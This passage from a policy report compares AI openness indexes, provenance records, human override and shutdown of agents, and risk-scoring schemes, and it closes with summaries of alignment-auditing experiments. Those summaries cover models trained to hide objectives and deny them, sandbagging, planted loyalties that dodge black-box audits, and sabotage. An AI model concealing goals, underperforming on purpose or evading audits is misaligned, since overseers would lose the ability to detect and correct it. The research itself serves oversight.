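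Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain the European Open Source AI Index, which grades a base model's data separately from the data used to turn it into the final product. The index currently has 12 criteria and ranks models rather than sorting them into classes. Its forerunner, described in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, gave each criterion 1 point for open, 0.5 for partly open and 0 for closed.

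The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* and *Mistral Large 3* pages show how far two models with open weights can differ. OLMo comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute in the US, and Mistral Large 3 comes from Mistral, a French company.

| Criterion | OLMo 3.1 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | Released and documented | No information |
| Final model's training data | Released | No information |
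| Base model's weights | Available | Available |
| Final model's weights | Available | Available |
| Training code | Available | None found |
| Documentation of the code | Thorough | None |
| Hardware architecture | Documented | No information |
| Preprint | Detailed | None found |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Available | None |
| Model card | Overview with links to details | Mostly about running the model |
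| Datasheet | Available | None |
| Licence | Open | Open |

The entries can contain mistakes. In April 2026, Mistral's model card entry linked to a card for a model from another company, MiniMax, so the description of that card may be wrong.

Without documented data, the agency could still measure how often Mistral's model is wrong about the agency's own applicants, but it could not check whether published test results reflect memorised answers, or trace an error to the training data. Liesenfeld (2025), a co-founder of the index, argues that proper evaluation of the model is "impossible" without such documentation, which seems too strong given what the agency could still measure.

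For some purposes the two models give a deployer the same control, since the agency could freeze, modify or roll back its own copy of either. Size might matter more than openness. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, which take up about 1,350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while this version of OLMo has 32 billion, which take up about 64 gigabytes. An agency that can't afford machines for the larger model would have to rent it, and would lose much of the control that open weights offer.

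The two schemes can also give very different results. BLOOMZ, an older research model, was third in the index in August 2026. White and colleagues would not put BLOOM, the model it came from, in any class because BLOOM's licence restricts some uses. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the index's website, warns that a single approach to openness can mislead because a lawyer and a researcher need different things. A deployer that wants to repair faults should look first at the weights, data and training code, and then check that the licence allows its intended use.

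### Grading control over data

Control over data depends on which data the deployer needs to inspect or correct. A fault can come from the original training data, the fine-tuning data, or the inputs the system receives in use. User data that the system stores can also cause harm if it is wrong or misused.

| Data | Weak control | Partial control | Strong control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer gives only a general description | The deployer can search the data but not change it | The deployer can correct the data and retrain the model |
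| Fine-tuning data | A contractor prepared it and keeps it | The deployer has a copy but no history of the changes | The deployer has the data and its history, and can repeat the fine-tuning |
| Live inputs | Another company supplies them and nobody logs them | The deployer logs them but can't correct the source | The deployer can log, correct and block them |
| Retained user data | The host keeps it for an unknown period | The host deletes it on request or after a fixed time | The deployer stores it and can correct or delete it |

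An agency that rents its model could have strong control over live inputs but weak control over training data. It could fix a faulty online form the same day, but could not remove a rule about empty boxes that the model had learned in training. Even an organization with strong control over training data may be unable to remove the influence of one person's data from a finished model without retraining it.

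### How provenance records work, and where they break

A provenance record links each version of a dataset to the version it came from. Suppose a landlords' association collects rent records and sells them to a data broker, who combines them with other records. A developer filters the result and trains a model on it, and a contractor then fine-tunes the model for the agency. Each organisation should give its new file an identifier and record its source files and what changed. To investigate the empty-box rule, the agency would follow these links back to the filter that removed most of the first-time renters who had paid.

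Data can't be traced past a missing record. If each of the five organisations independently has a 90% chance of keeping a complete record, there is only a 59% chance that all five records are complete. The broker might also give the combined records new numbers and discard the old ones. Cryptographic hashes can't reconnect the new records to the old, because even a harmless change of format produces a different hash, so someone still has to record that one file came from the other.

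White and colleagues cite a finding that 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence. They also describe developers who fine-tune a restrictively licensed model and release the result under a more permissive licence, which they have no right to do. A deployer who reads only the latest licence would not know that the original terms still apply.

The Model Openness Framework includes a simple provenance record, a file that comes with each release and names the producer, the original model, any later treatment such as fine-tuning, and the licence for each component. A deployer could follow the chain from one model's file to the next. But the instructions exclude any component that lacks an open licence, so the file may omit the parts that a deployer most needs to ask about.

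Data generated by other models is especially hard to trace. BAAI, for example, used open-source models to create some of the training data for Aquila-VL-2B. A record can show which model generated a sentence, but not which of that model's own training examples led to it. If those examples were secret, the sentence can't be traced any further.

Some products also combine several models. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, passes each question to one of several open models (Dingemanse, 2025). Proton named the models but not the rules for choosing between them, so a user can't tell which one produced an answer. A deployer of such a product would need a log of which model and version produced each output before it could use any of the models' records.

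### Overriding and stopping a system

Staff can have some control even over a model that nobody at the agency can change. For example, a clerk may be able to overrule a score, or a manager may be able to halt a task the system has started. However, staff may be unable to use these powers in practice, even if a written policy grants them.

A clerk can overrule a wrong score only with time to check the application, enough information to recognise the mistake, and the authority to act on it. Suppose one clerk reviews 100 applications in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than five minutes for each, and a call to an applicant's employer might take 20. If the clerk can properly check a quarter of the applications, recognises half of the wrong scores among them, and feels free to overrule two-thirds of those, only about 8% of wrong scores get corrected. With four wrong scores a day, that is one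 correction every three days. Training the clerk to recognise every mistake would only double the number of corrections, because most applications would still not be properly checked.

Authority can be weak even when the rules are clear. A clerk has a reason to accept a score if she must justify each override in writing but not each acceptance, or if her manager will blame her when a tenant she approved stops paying. Information may be the hardest part to supply. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians were free to reject the biased model's predictions, but the predictions still made them much less accurate.

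A log of overrides can help reveal a fault. It should include the model version, the score, the clerk's decision and reason, and later the outcome. If clerks overrule 30% of low scores for people with an empty landlord box and 2% of other low scores, the agency has good reason to examine that box. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since the model may be accurate or the clerks may be approving everything. The agency can find out which by adding test applications with scores it knows are wrong. It should not use the log to punish clerks who overrule often, or they will stop overruling.

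Stopping a task midway is more complicated when a system acts as well as advises. Suppose the agency lets an AI agent send refusal letters and offer the flats to other applicants, and someone notices an error after 60 of 100 letters have gone out. Closing the chat window may not stop the agent if it is running on the host's machines. The agency needs to be able to cut off the agent's access to the agency's email and database even if the agent doesn't respond. It also needs a list of completed actions, so staff can write to the 60 people and withdraw any offers that are not yet binding.

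Control also depends on how quickly the agency can stop the agent. An agent that sends a letter every ten seconds will send 30 more if it takes five minutes to stop, and 120 more if the only person with the right password takes 20 minutes to answer the phone. The agency could limit the damage by holding letters in a queue for an hour, or by requiring approval before the agent offers a flat to someone else. To test the arrangement, it can start a batch of letters to made-up applicants, tell a clerk to stop it, and count the letters that still go out.

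## How do existing risk assessments count opacity and lack of control?

Most published risk assessments count opacity as a small part of a larger score, and few record whether the deployer could repair the system. In the questionnaire that Canadian government departments must complete, questions about the algorithm account for at most 15 of the 169 points. A security score for AI agents treats opacity as one of ten equal factors. Bank regulators describe what makes a model risky but leave the weighting to the banks. How an assessment scores unanswered questions can matter more than any of these weights, because a deployer with an opaque system will be able to answer few questions about it.

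### Canada's 169 points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Departments must also publish the results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists the maximum score for each area of risk.

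| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The algorithm questions cover whether the system can explain its outputs, along with other subjects such as whether it keeps learning in use and how it treats characteristics protected by discrimination law. Opacity therefore accounts for less than 9% of the total.

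A system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts it in one of four levels: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%. With percentages rounded to whole numbers, Level I ends at 43 points, Level II at 85 and Level III at 127. Each level is about 42 points wide, so the 15 algorithm points can raise a system by one level at most. A system with 35 points from other areas would move from Level I to Level II if it also got all 15, while one with 20 would stay in Level I.

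The level determines what the department must do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how much people must take part in decisions.

A low weight for opacity is reasonable up to a point. Opacity doesn't harm anyone directly, so a system that can ruin someone's finances should score higher than an opaque one that sorts mail. But because the questionnaire adds points, opacity raises the score by the same amount whether a system handles finances or mail. If opacity mainly makes faults last longer, it should count for more in systems whose faults do more damage each day.

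The 41 questions about mitigation are scored separately, for up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 62 of these points (80%), the system's raw score falls by 15%. Otherwise it doesn't change. For example, a system with a raw score of 95 (56%) is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to about 81 (48%), which is Level II. Audit trails and the ability to give reasons for decisions count as mitigation, so they affect the score only if they help the department reach 62 points.

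### A benefits system that can't give reasons

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance project show how the scoring works in practice. Officers sometimes have to recalculate a claim when they receive new information, such as an employer's record of someone's work. There have been about 300,000 of these recalculations each year since 2013, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

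To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the "no change" cases and have officers concentrate on the rest.

The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. The published results list only two questions about the algorithm, where the present version has nine.

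| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Project | 2 |
| Algorithm | 0 |
| Decision | 1 |
| Impact | 9 |
| Data | 18 |
| Raw impact score | 30 |

This put the system in Level I, so the department did not need a peer review, did not have to notify claimants, and could let the system make decisions without direct human involvement. It still had to publish a general explanation of common results.

The algorithm scored zero because the department answered "No" to the questions of whether the algorithm would be a trade secret and whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain. Later in the form, the department answered "No" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required.

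These answers can both be true. The department's analysts may be able to describe how a random forest works and what data this one uses, even though the software gives no reason for an individual prediction. But a claimant whose case the department has closed would want the reason for her own result. A random forest is also awkward to follow by hand, because following it means tracing the claim through every tree and combining the results. "Yes" would have been at least as good an answer to the question about explanation.

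Two other answers are harder to reconcile. The department said that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points to its raw score. It also said that it used the information in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which earned it a mitigation point. Staff fill in the form themselves, and the scoring does not penalise contradictions like this one.

The missing reasons had no visible effect on the result. The department earned 29 mitigation points and got no deduction, so its final score was the same as its raw score. On today's scale, a score of 30 would be 14 points short of Level II, so the department would have needed 14 of the 15 algorithm points to move up a level. The same project would probably score differently on the present form, but the comparison roughly shows how little the answers about opacity could have changed the result.

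According to the department, the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This might mean that nine in ten of the claims it marks "no change" are unchanged. In that case, about 100 of every 1,000 closed claims should have led to a change, and some of those claimants would be owed money. Department agents check a random sample of these claims, and officers recalculate a claim if the claimant enquires about it. Recalculation depends on claimants having a reason to enquire, and at Level I the department doesn't have to tell them that a model was involved.

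The department did better on records and human control. It logs changes to the model, records which version it used for each decision, and allows officers to override the system. These measures would help it trace and correct a fault, but they earned only mitigation points, which did not change the result in this case.

Only three of the 18 points in the data area came from questions about who controlled the data (the federal government) and who collected it (the department). Of the rest, six came from the use of personal information, four from combining several sources, four from the connection to other IT systems, and one from the data's security classification. A department could have complete control over its data and still score high in this area, because the questions mostly measure how sensitive and complicated the data is.

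### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8, from 2026, starts with a technical flaw's severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" because an agent that can act on its own may turn a small flaw into a large problem.

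The size of the uplift depends on ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, the tools it can use, how long it keeps information, and its opacity. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Opacity score | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full traceability, with deterministic logging |
| 0.5 | Partial or fragmented logs and "black box" reasoning |
| 1 | Low visibility, with no way to trace why the agent took an action |

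This scale combines documentation with explainability. If an agent logs every email it sends but nobody can explain why it sent them, the complete log suggests a score near 0, but the last row seems to require a 1. The scale also leaves out training data, so keeping the dataset secret would not affect the score.

The formula is:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

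final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an error spreads from one agent to others. The base score is 7.1, the factors add up to 8, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, and the final score rounds to 9.4. If the company made its agents fully traceable, the opacity score would fall from 1 to 0 and the sum from 8 to 7. The uplift would then be 1.97 and the final score 9.1.

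OWASP warns against giving much weight to the decimals and treats scores in the same severity band as equivalent when deciding what to fix first. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are all "Critical", so removing all the opacity in this example would not change its priority.

The effect of opacity depends on the base score. When safeguards are weak, it can add at most (10 − base score) × 0.1 × threat multiplier. Repeating the calculation for some of OWASP's other examples gives these results:

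| Example | Base score | OWASP's final score | Final score with no opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Manipulated goals | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The flaw moves to a lower band, from High to Medium, only in the last example. Opacity affects the score least when the underlying flaw is most severe, because the scale stops at 10 and a score of 9.4 has almost no room to rise. Under the earlier delay formula, by contrast, slow detection has a larger effect when the fault is more severe.

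OWASP gives opacity the full score of 1 in all ten of its worked examples. That may be realistic for agents built on language models, but a factor that hardly varies can't help a company decide which agent to fix first. The formula also multiplies and adds scores that OWASP describes as ordinal, so it is open to Wheeler's objection to arithmetic on ranks.

Opacity can have a larger effect through the mitigation factor. Strong safeguards would reduce the score for cascading failures from 9.4 to 6.3, while full traceability would reduce it by only about 0.3. But OWASP tells assessors to assume that safeguards are weak unless they can demonstrate otherwise, and a safeguard counts as strong only if someone has validated it under real operating conditions. A company that can't trace its agents' actions will find this hard to do, so it could miss out on the larger reduction as well.

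None of the ten factors covers whether the deployer can inspect, retrain or roll back the model. Several do cover things a deployer can usually change even when it rents the model, such as which tools the agent can reach. OWASP recommends limiting these first when the uplift is much larger than the base score. In the manipulated-goals example, a company could restrict the agent's memory to a single session and stop it from changing its own goals. Under the formula, this would reduce the score from 7.1 to 5.9, a larger drop than removing the opacity would produce.

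### How banks sort their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and a large bank may have hundreds. They sort these models into tiers to decide which to examine most closely. A top-tier model might need independent testing before use and again every year, while a bottom-tier model might need only an entry in a register.

In the UK, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) since May 2024. Under the first principle, banks identify their models and sort them into risk tiers. The principles also cover models from outside suppliers. Banks assign tiers according to a model's materiality, meaning how much depends on it, and its complexity. For newer techniques, the assessment of complexity can include how explainable and transparent the model is. Opacity can therefore move a model into a higher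 tier, but each bank decides how much opacity counts.

In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it makes, and also depends on the quality of its inputs and on limits in the data. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, which a bank might measure by the value of the loans the model affects.

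Suppose a bank uses one neural network to file internal emails, another to approve mortgages, and a short formula to approve car loans. The email network is complex but immaterial, so the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in its use. Both lending models are material and deserve closer examination. The mortgage network probably deserves the most, because it is also complex. SR 26-2 has no points system or formula for weighing materiality and complexity, so each bank has to make the judgement.

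The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a bank that follows it closely may still miss harm to its customers. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred people might have little effect on a large bank's profits.

SR 26-2 covers secrecy in a separate section on outside suppliers. Under this guidance, a bank that does not receive a supplier's code, data or methods should still try to understand the model's design and development data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance does not count the missing information towards the model's inherent risk, so a bank could give the same tier to two equally complex models even if only one has full records.

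The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank's existing governance should determine the controls for them. If a bank replaced its loan formula with a language model, the new model would fall outside SR 26-2, even though its decisions would be harder to explain. The exclusion may be temporary. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded types, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks. SR 26-2 is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

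Singapore has taken a broader approach. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's account of the draft, describes a test with three parts:

- Impact is what could happen to the institution, its customers and others if the system fails.
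- Complexity depends on the technology, its application and its data.
- Reliance is how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it.

Unlike SR 26-2's definition of model risk, the test explicitly covers customers. Its measure of reliance also covers part of control, since people who closely oversee a system may be able to stop a bad decision. But a bank could have staff check every output of a model and still have no power to repair it.

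MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* page. The requirements for oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle in October 2028. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes a general expectation that institutions will apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, but does not mention the three-part test, so institutions would do well to check the final text before building their tiers around the draft. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

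### Is complexity a good guide to risk?

ASIFMA (2026), an Asian financial industry association with about 150 member firms, objected to the second part of the Singapore test in its response to the draft. It argues that complexity should not be a main driver of risk ratings, because a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may do little harm. The measure would also date quickly, since technology that seems advanced today may soon be ordinary. And if every AI agent counts as complex, the label can't separate risky agents from safe ones. Most members wanted impact and reliance to determine the rating, with the model's technical characteristics as secondary adjustments.

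ASIFMA's members would bear the cost of stricter ratings, but its argument about simple models is sound. The letting agency's empty-box rule could fit in one line of a spreadsheet and still keep first-time renters from getting homes. Complexity is also a poor measure of opacity, because a short formula can be a trade secret and a large neural network can come with thorough records.

But a rating based only on impact and reliance leaves out how long a fault will last. In the earlier illustration, the letting chain relied on the model equally in both cases, yet its applicants lost nine times as much when the repair took nine times as long. Such a rating would put the two cases in the same tier.

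SR 26-2 suggests a way to meet the objection while still counting complexity. It considers inherent risk in the context of materiality, so a complex tool that affects nobody can stay in a low tier, while complexity still counts among high-stakes models. This is close to the secondary role that ASIFMA proposes. The remaining disagreement is over how much weight to give complexity in a high-impact model. That should probably depend on whether the complexity makes faults harder to find or fix.

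Complexity is only a rough substitute for measuring opacity and lack of control. A bank would do better to assess them directly. It could ask whether staff can get the reasons for an output, whether it has records of the training data, and how quickly it could return to an earlier version.

In its response, ASIFMA also describes suppliers frequently changing their AI products without notice and providing limited information about the data behind them. It presents these problems as reasons to ask less of financial institutions. It argues that expectations should reflect how much control and visibility a firm has, and that firms should not have to meet life-cycle obligations for AI that runs entirely in a supplier's environment.

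This makes some sense, because a bank can't retrain a model it has never held. But if weak control reduced a bank's duties, it would have less reason to choose a supplier that offers more control. MAS appears to have decided against a general exemption. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, even if another company develops or operates it.

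### Can strength in one area offset weakness in another?

When an assessment adds points, a good result in one area can make up for a bad one elsewhere. Suppose two systems each score 60 on Canada's scale, which puts both in Level II. The first gets all 15 algorithm points and 45 from other areas, while the second gets all 60 from other areas. The department would have the same duties for both, although only the first has a serious problem with its algorithm. The Foundation Model Transparency Index total has a similar weakness, since a disclosure on one topic can make up for a missing disclosure on an unrelated one.

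The alternative is to rate each area separately and require an acceptable result in all of them. The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, largely does this. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first decides how much protection the application needs in each dimension. Where the need is more than low, the developer sets criteria and documents the measures taken, and the assessor judges the remaining risk.

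Suppose the letting agency's model has excellent data protection, but staff can't get the reasons for its scores. The agency could not use the strong data protection to offset the lack of transparency. The assessor would have to decide whether the remaining transparency risk was acceptable for decisions about people's homes. A model that sorts the agency's own maintenance photographs might need little transparency, so the same opacity would not matter. The stakes determine how strict the test is, whereas in Canada's system they add points.

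Separate ratings are less convenient than a total score. The agency would get six judgements and no single number for ranking its systems, and two assessors might disagree about what counts as acceptable. The dimensions can also conflict. Detailed logs make a system easier to audit, but they may store more personal data than the agency needs. The catalogue has a final step for considering such conflicts, where the assessor still faces trade-offs but has to describe them, instead of leaving them hidden in a sum.

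Points are still useful for sorting many systems quickly, as long as a total can't hide a serious weakness. OWASP is working on decision trees to accompany its numerical score. A tree could send any agent that staff can't stop straight to urgent review, whatever its other scores.

### What should an assessor do with an unknown answer?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it can make the score too low, because a department that doesn't know whether its supplier's model is hard to explain has to score it as if it were easy to explain.

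Suppose the letting agency uses the questionnaire, which has an open licence. The answers it knows add up to 35 points. The supplier has not replied to its other questions, whose answers could add up to 12 more. Under the Canadian rule the score is 35, which is 21% and Level I. If all the missing answers were bad, the score would be 47, which is 28% and Level II. The agency would therefore be placed at a lower level if the supplier stayed silent than if it admitted to the problems.

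The rule has a practical justification. Departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when many answers don't exist yet. If every unknown counted as the worst case, many harmless projects would start at a high level, and the result would be little help in planning. Departments have to complete the form again before the system goes into use, and should be ready to provide evidence for their answers. But the rule still applies in this second round, when a department using a rented model may know no more than it did in the first.

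NIST's playbook for its AI risk framework treats a third party's obstruction of risk mapping as a sign of higher risk. Under the framework itself, failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. Obstruction is different because a supplier who obstructs an assessment often knows the answer and has chosen not to give it.

A made-up example shows how much the agency might learn from a supplier's refusal to share test results. Suppose 20 out of 100 suppliers have a model with a serious fault that they know about. Of those 20, 60% refuse to share their results, and 30% of the other 80 refuse for ordinary commercial reasons. That makes 12 refusals from suppliers with such a fault and 24 from suppliers without one. A refusal therefore raises the chance of such a fault from 20% to 12 ÷ 36, or about 33%. That is a good reason for more caution, though most of the suppliers who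 refuse would not have such a fault.

If the supplier instead says that it never ran the tests, then nobody has looked for the fault and there is no result to hide. If suppliers with and without faults are equally likely to skip the tests, the chance of a fault stays at 20%. The agency should record whether the supplier withheld the results or never ran the tests, since "unknown" could mean either.

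Under another approach in the Singapore draft, as ASIFMA quotes it, institutions should carry out "compensatory testing" to fill gaps left by suppliers' inadequate disclosures. ASIFMA reasonably asks how to decide when a disclosure is inadequate and how this would apply to commercial or open-source models.

| Source | Treatment of missing information | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, questions about risk | Choose the lowest-scoring option | Lowers it |
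| Canada, questions about mitigation | Choose the lowest-scoring option | Gives no credit |
| OWASP, safeguards | Assume they are weak unless someone has shown otherwise | Raises it |
| NIST playbook, obstruction by suppliers | Treat it as a sign of higher risk | Raises it |
| Singapore draft, inadequate disclosure | Test the system to fill the gap | Depends on the test |

Testing is the most useful of these responses when the agency can do it, because it replaces a guess with evidence. The agency could find the empty-box rule this way without the supplier's help. But test applications would not reveal whether the supplier has permission to use its training data or plans to withdraw the model next month. For these questions, the agency should mark the answer as unknown and calculate the score twice, using the best and worst possible answers.

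## Does access to a model and its data help auditors find faults?

Auditors can find more kinds of fault when they have more access, but the most useful kind of access depends on the fault. In the experiment closest to a direct test, three teams with access to a model's weights and training data discovered an objective its makers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. In later experiments, auditors have often done better with good black-box methods than with tools for looking inside the model. In two well-known cases outside the laboratory, researchers found serious faults without access to the weights because they had records of what later happened to patients.

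### Five kinds of access

An auditor of the letting agency's scoring model might have any of these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Check what the developer says it built and tested | The developer never tested the model on first-time renters |
| Black-box | Submit applications and compare the scores | Emptying the landlord box lowers the score |
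| White-box | Examine or alter the model's internal values, and train it further | The model reacts badly to a combination of answers that nobody thought to test |
| Training data | Search and count the records | A filter removed most of the first-time renters who had paid |
| Internal records and staff | Read logs, complaints and unpublished tests, and question the people who wrote them | Clerks reported the problem in March and nobody acted |

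An auditor can have one kind of access without the others, and people use the labels loosely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts data, code, documentation and the developer's own test findings in another category, "outside-the-box" access. It concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. If a supplier tells the letting agency that its model passed a white-box audit, the agency should ask whether the auditors saw the rental records.

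*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. This access also lets auditors try cases that have not come up yet and use the same tests on any type of model. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a rented model, which the host may change soon after the audit, and for a language model that behaves differently when a question looks like a test.

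The main weakness of black-box testing is that the auditor has to think of the right test. The letting agency's form has too many combinations of boxes to try by hand, and a language model that reads free text has no fixed set of boxes to combine.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a concealed aim and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. The aim was to exploit quirks in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 quirks, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing the quirks, then trained it to exploit them and to deny doing so.

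The four teams had up to three days and did not know what they were looking for. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

This is suggestive, but there were only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, it would still have been the black-box team one time in four. The teams may also have differed in skill. And since every winning team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which of the two they needed. The data was probably more helpful than usual, because it included documents that described the quirks in plain words. A developer's real training data is unlikely to explain the model's faults.

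This kind of experiment is hard to repeat with people, who can't investigate the same model twice once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by using AI agents as the auditors. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving the puzzle, which supports the original result. But its researchers had used this puzzle to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

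### When black-box methods did better

A much larger comparison points the other way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each attempt with ten guesses. The attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. These are some of the results:

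| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings of answers for the model to finish | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Records of test conversations run by another auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
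| A change to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks a model's internal numerical values into recognisable topics. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the scepticism in 15 of 16. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped with those models. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the users it wrote kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

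Audits usually failed on the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate for this group was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An auditor can also have access and fail to use it well. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a basic version of the plain-text tool, the agent didn't use it at all in two-thirds of its attempts. The honesty tool misled the agent, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

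Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got a similar result with simpler secrets. They trained each model to know the user's gender, follow a coded instruction or keep a secret word, and to deny it. When an auditor asked directly, the best black-box methods revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time, but no method worked well on the secret word. White-box tools generally improved on just reading the model's answers, but by less than the best black-box methods did. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so its internal values may hold no trace of it at that moment.

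These results don't show that black-box access is enough. Neither experiment let the auditor search the training data, though that may have mattered most to the three winning teams. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty they had planted in a model, while a check of the training data flagged the examples that had taught it. The winning black-box methods also need more than a chat window, because the auditor has to start the model's answer for it or make it write the user's side of the conversation. A letting agency that rents a model may find that the host allows neither. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent might get more out of the tools that this one neglected.

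White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further, which can expose a model that deliberately performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team under time pressure classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could train them. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. But the auditors couldn't safely treat a big improvement as proof of hiding, because the method might produce false alarms. A deployer might therefore be able to remove this fault without being sure that the model had it.

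Auditors do much better when the model doesn't conceal its faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. One person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve that about 3% of the time.

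The letting agency's scoring model has no hidden behaviour either. It applies the empty-box rule to everyone, but nobody has compared its scores with what the applicants went on to do. Most of the best-known faults that outsiders have found in real systems are ordinary ones like this.

### Three faults that outsiders found

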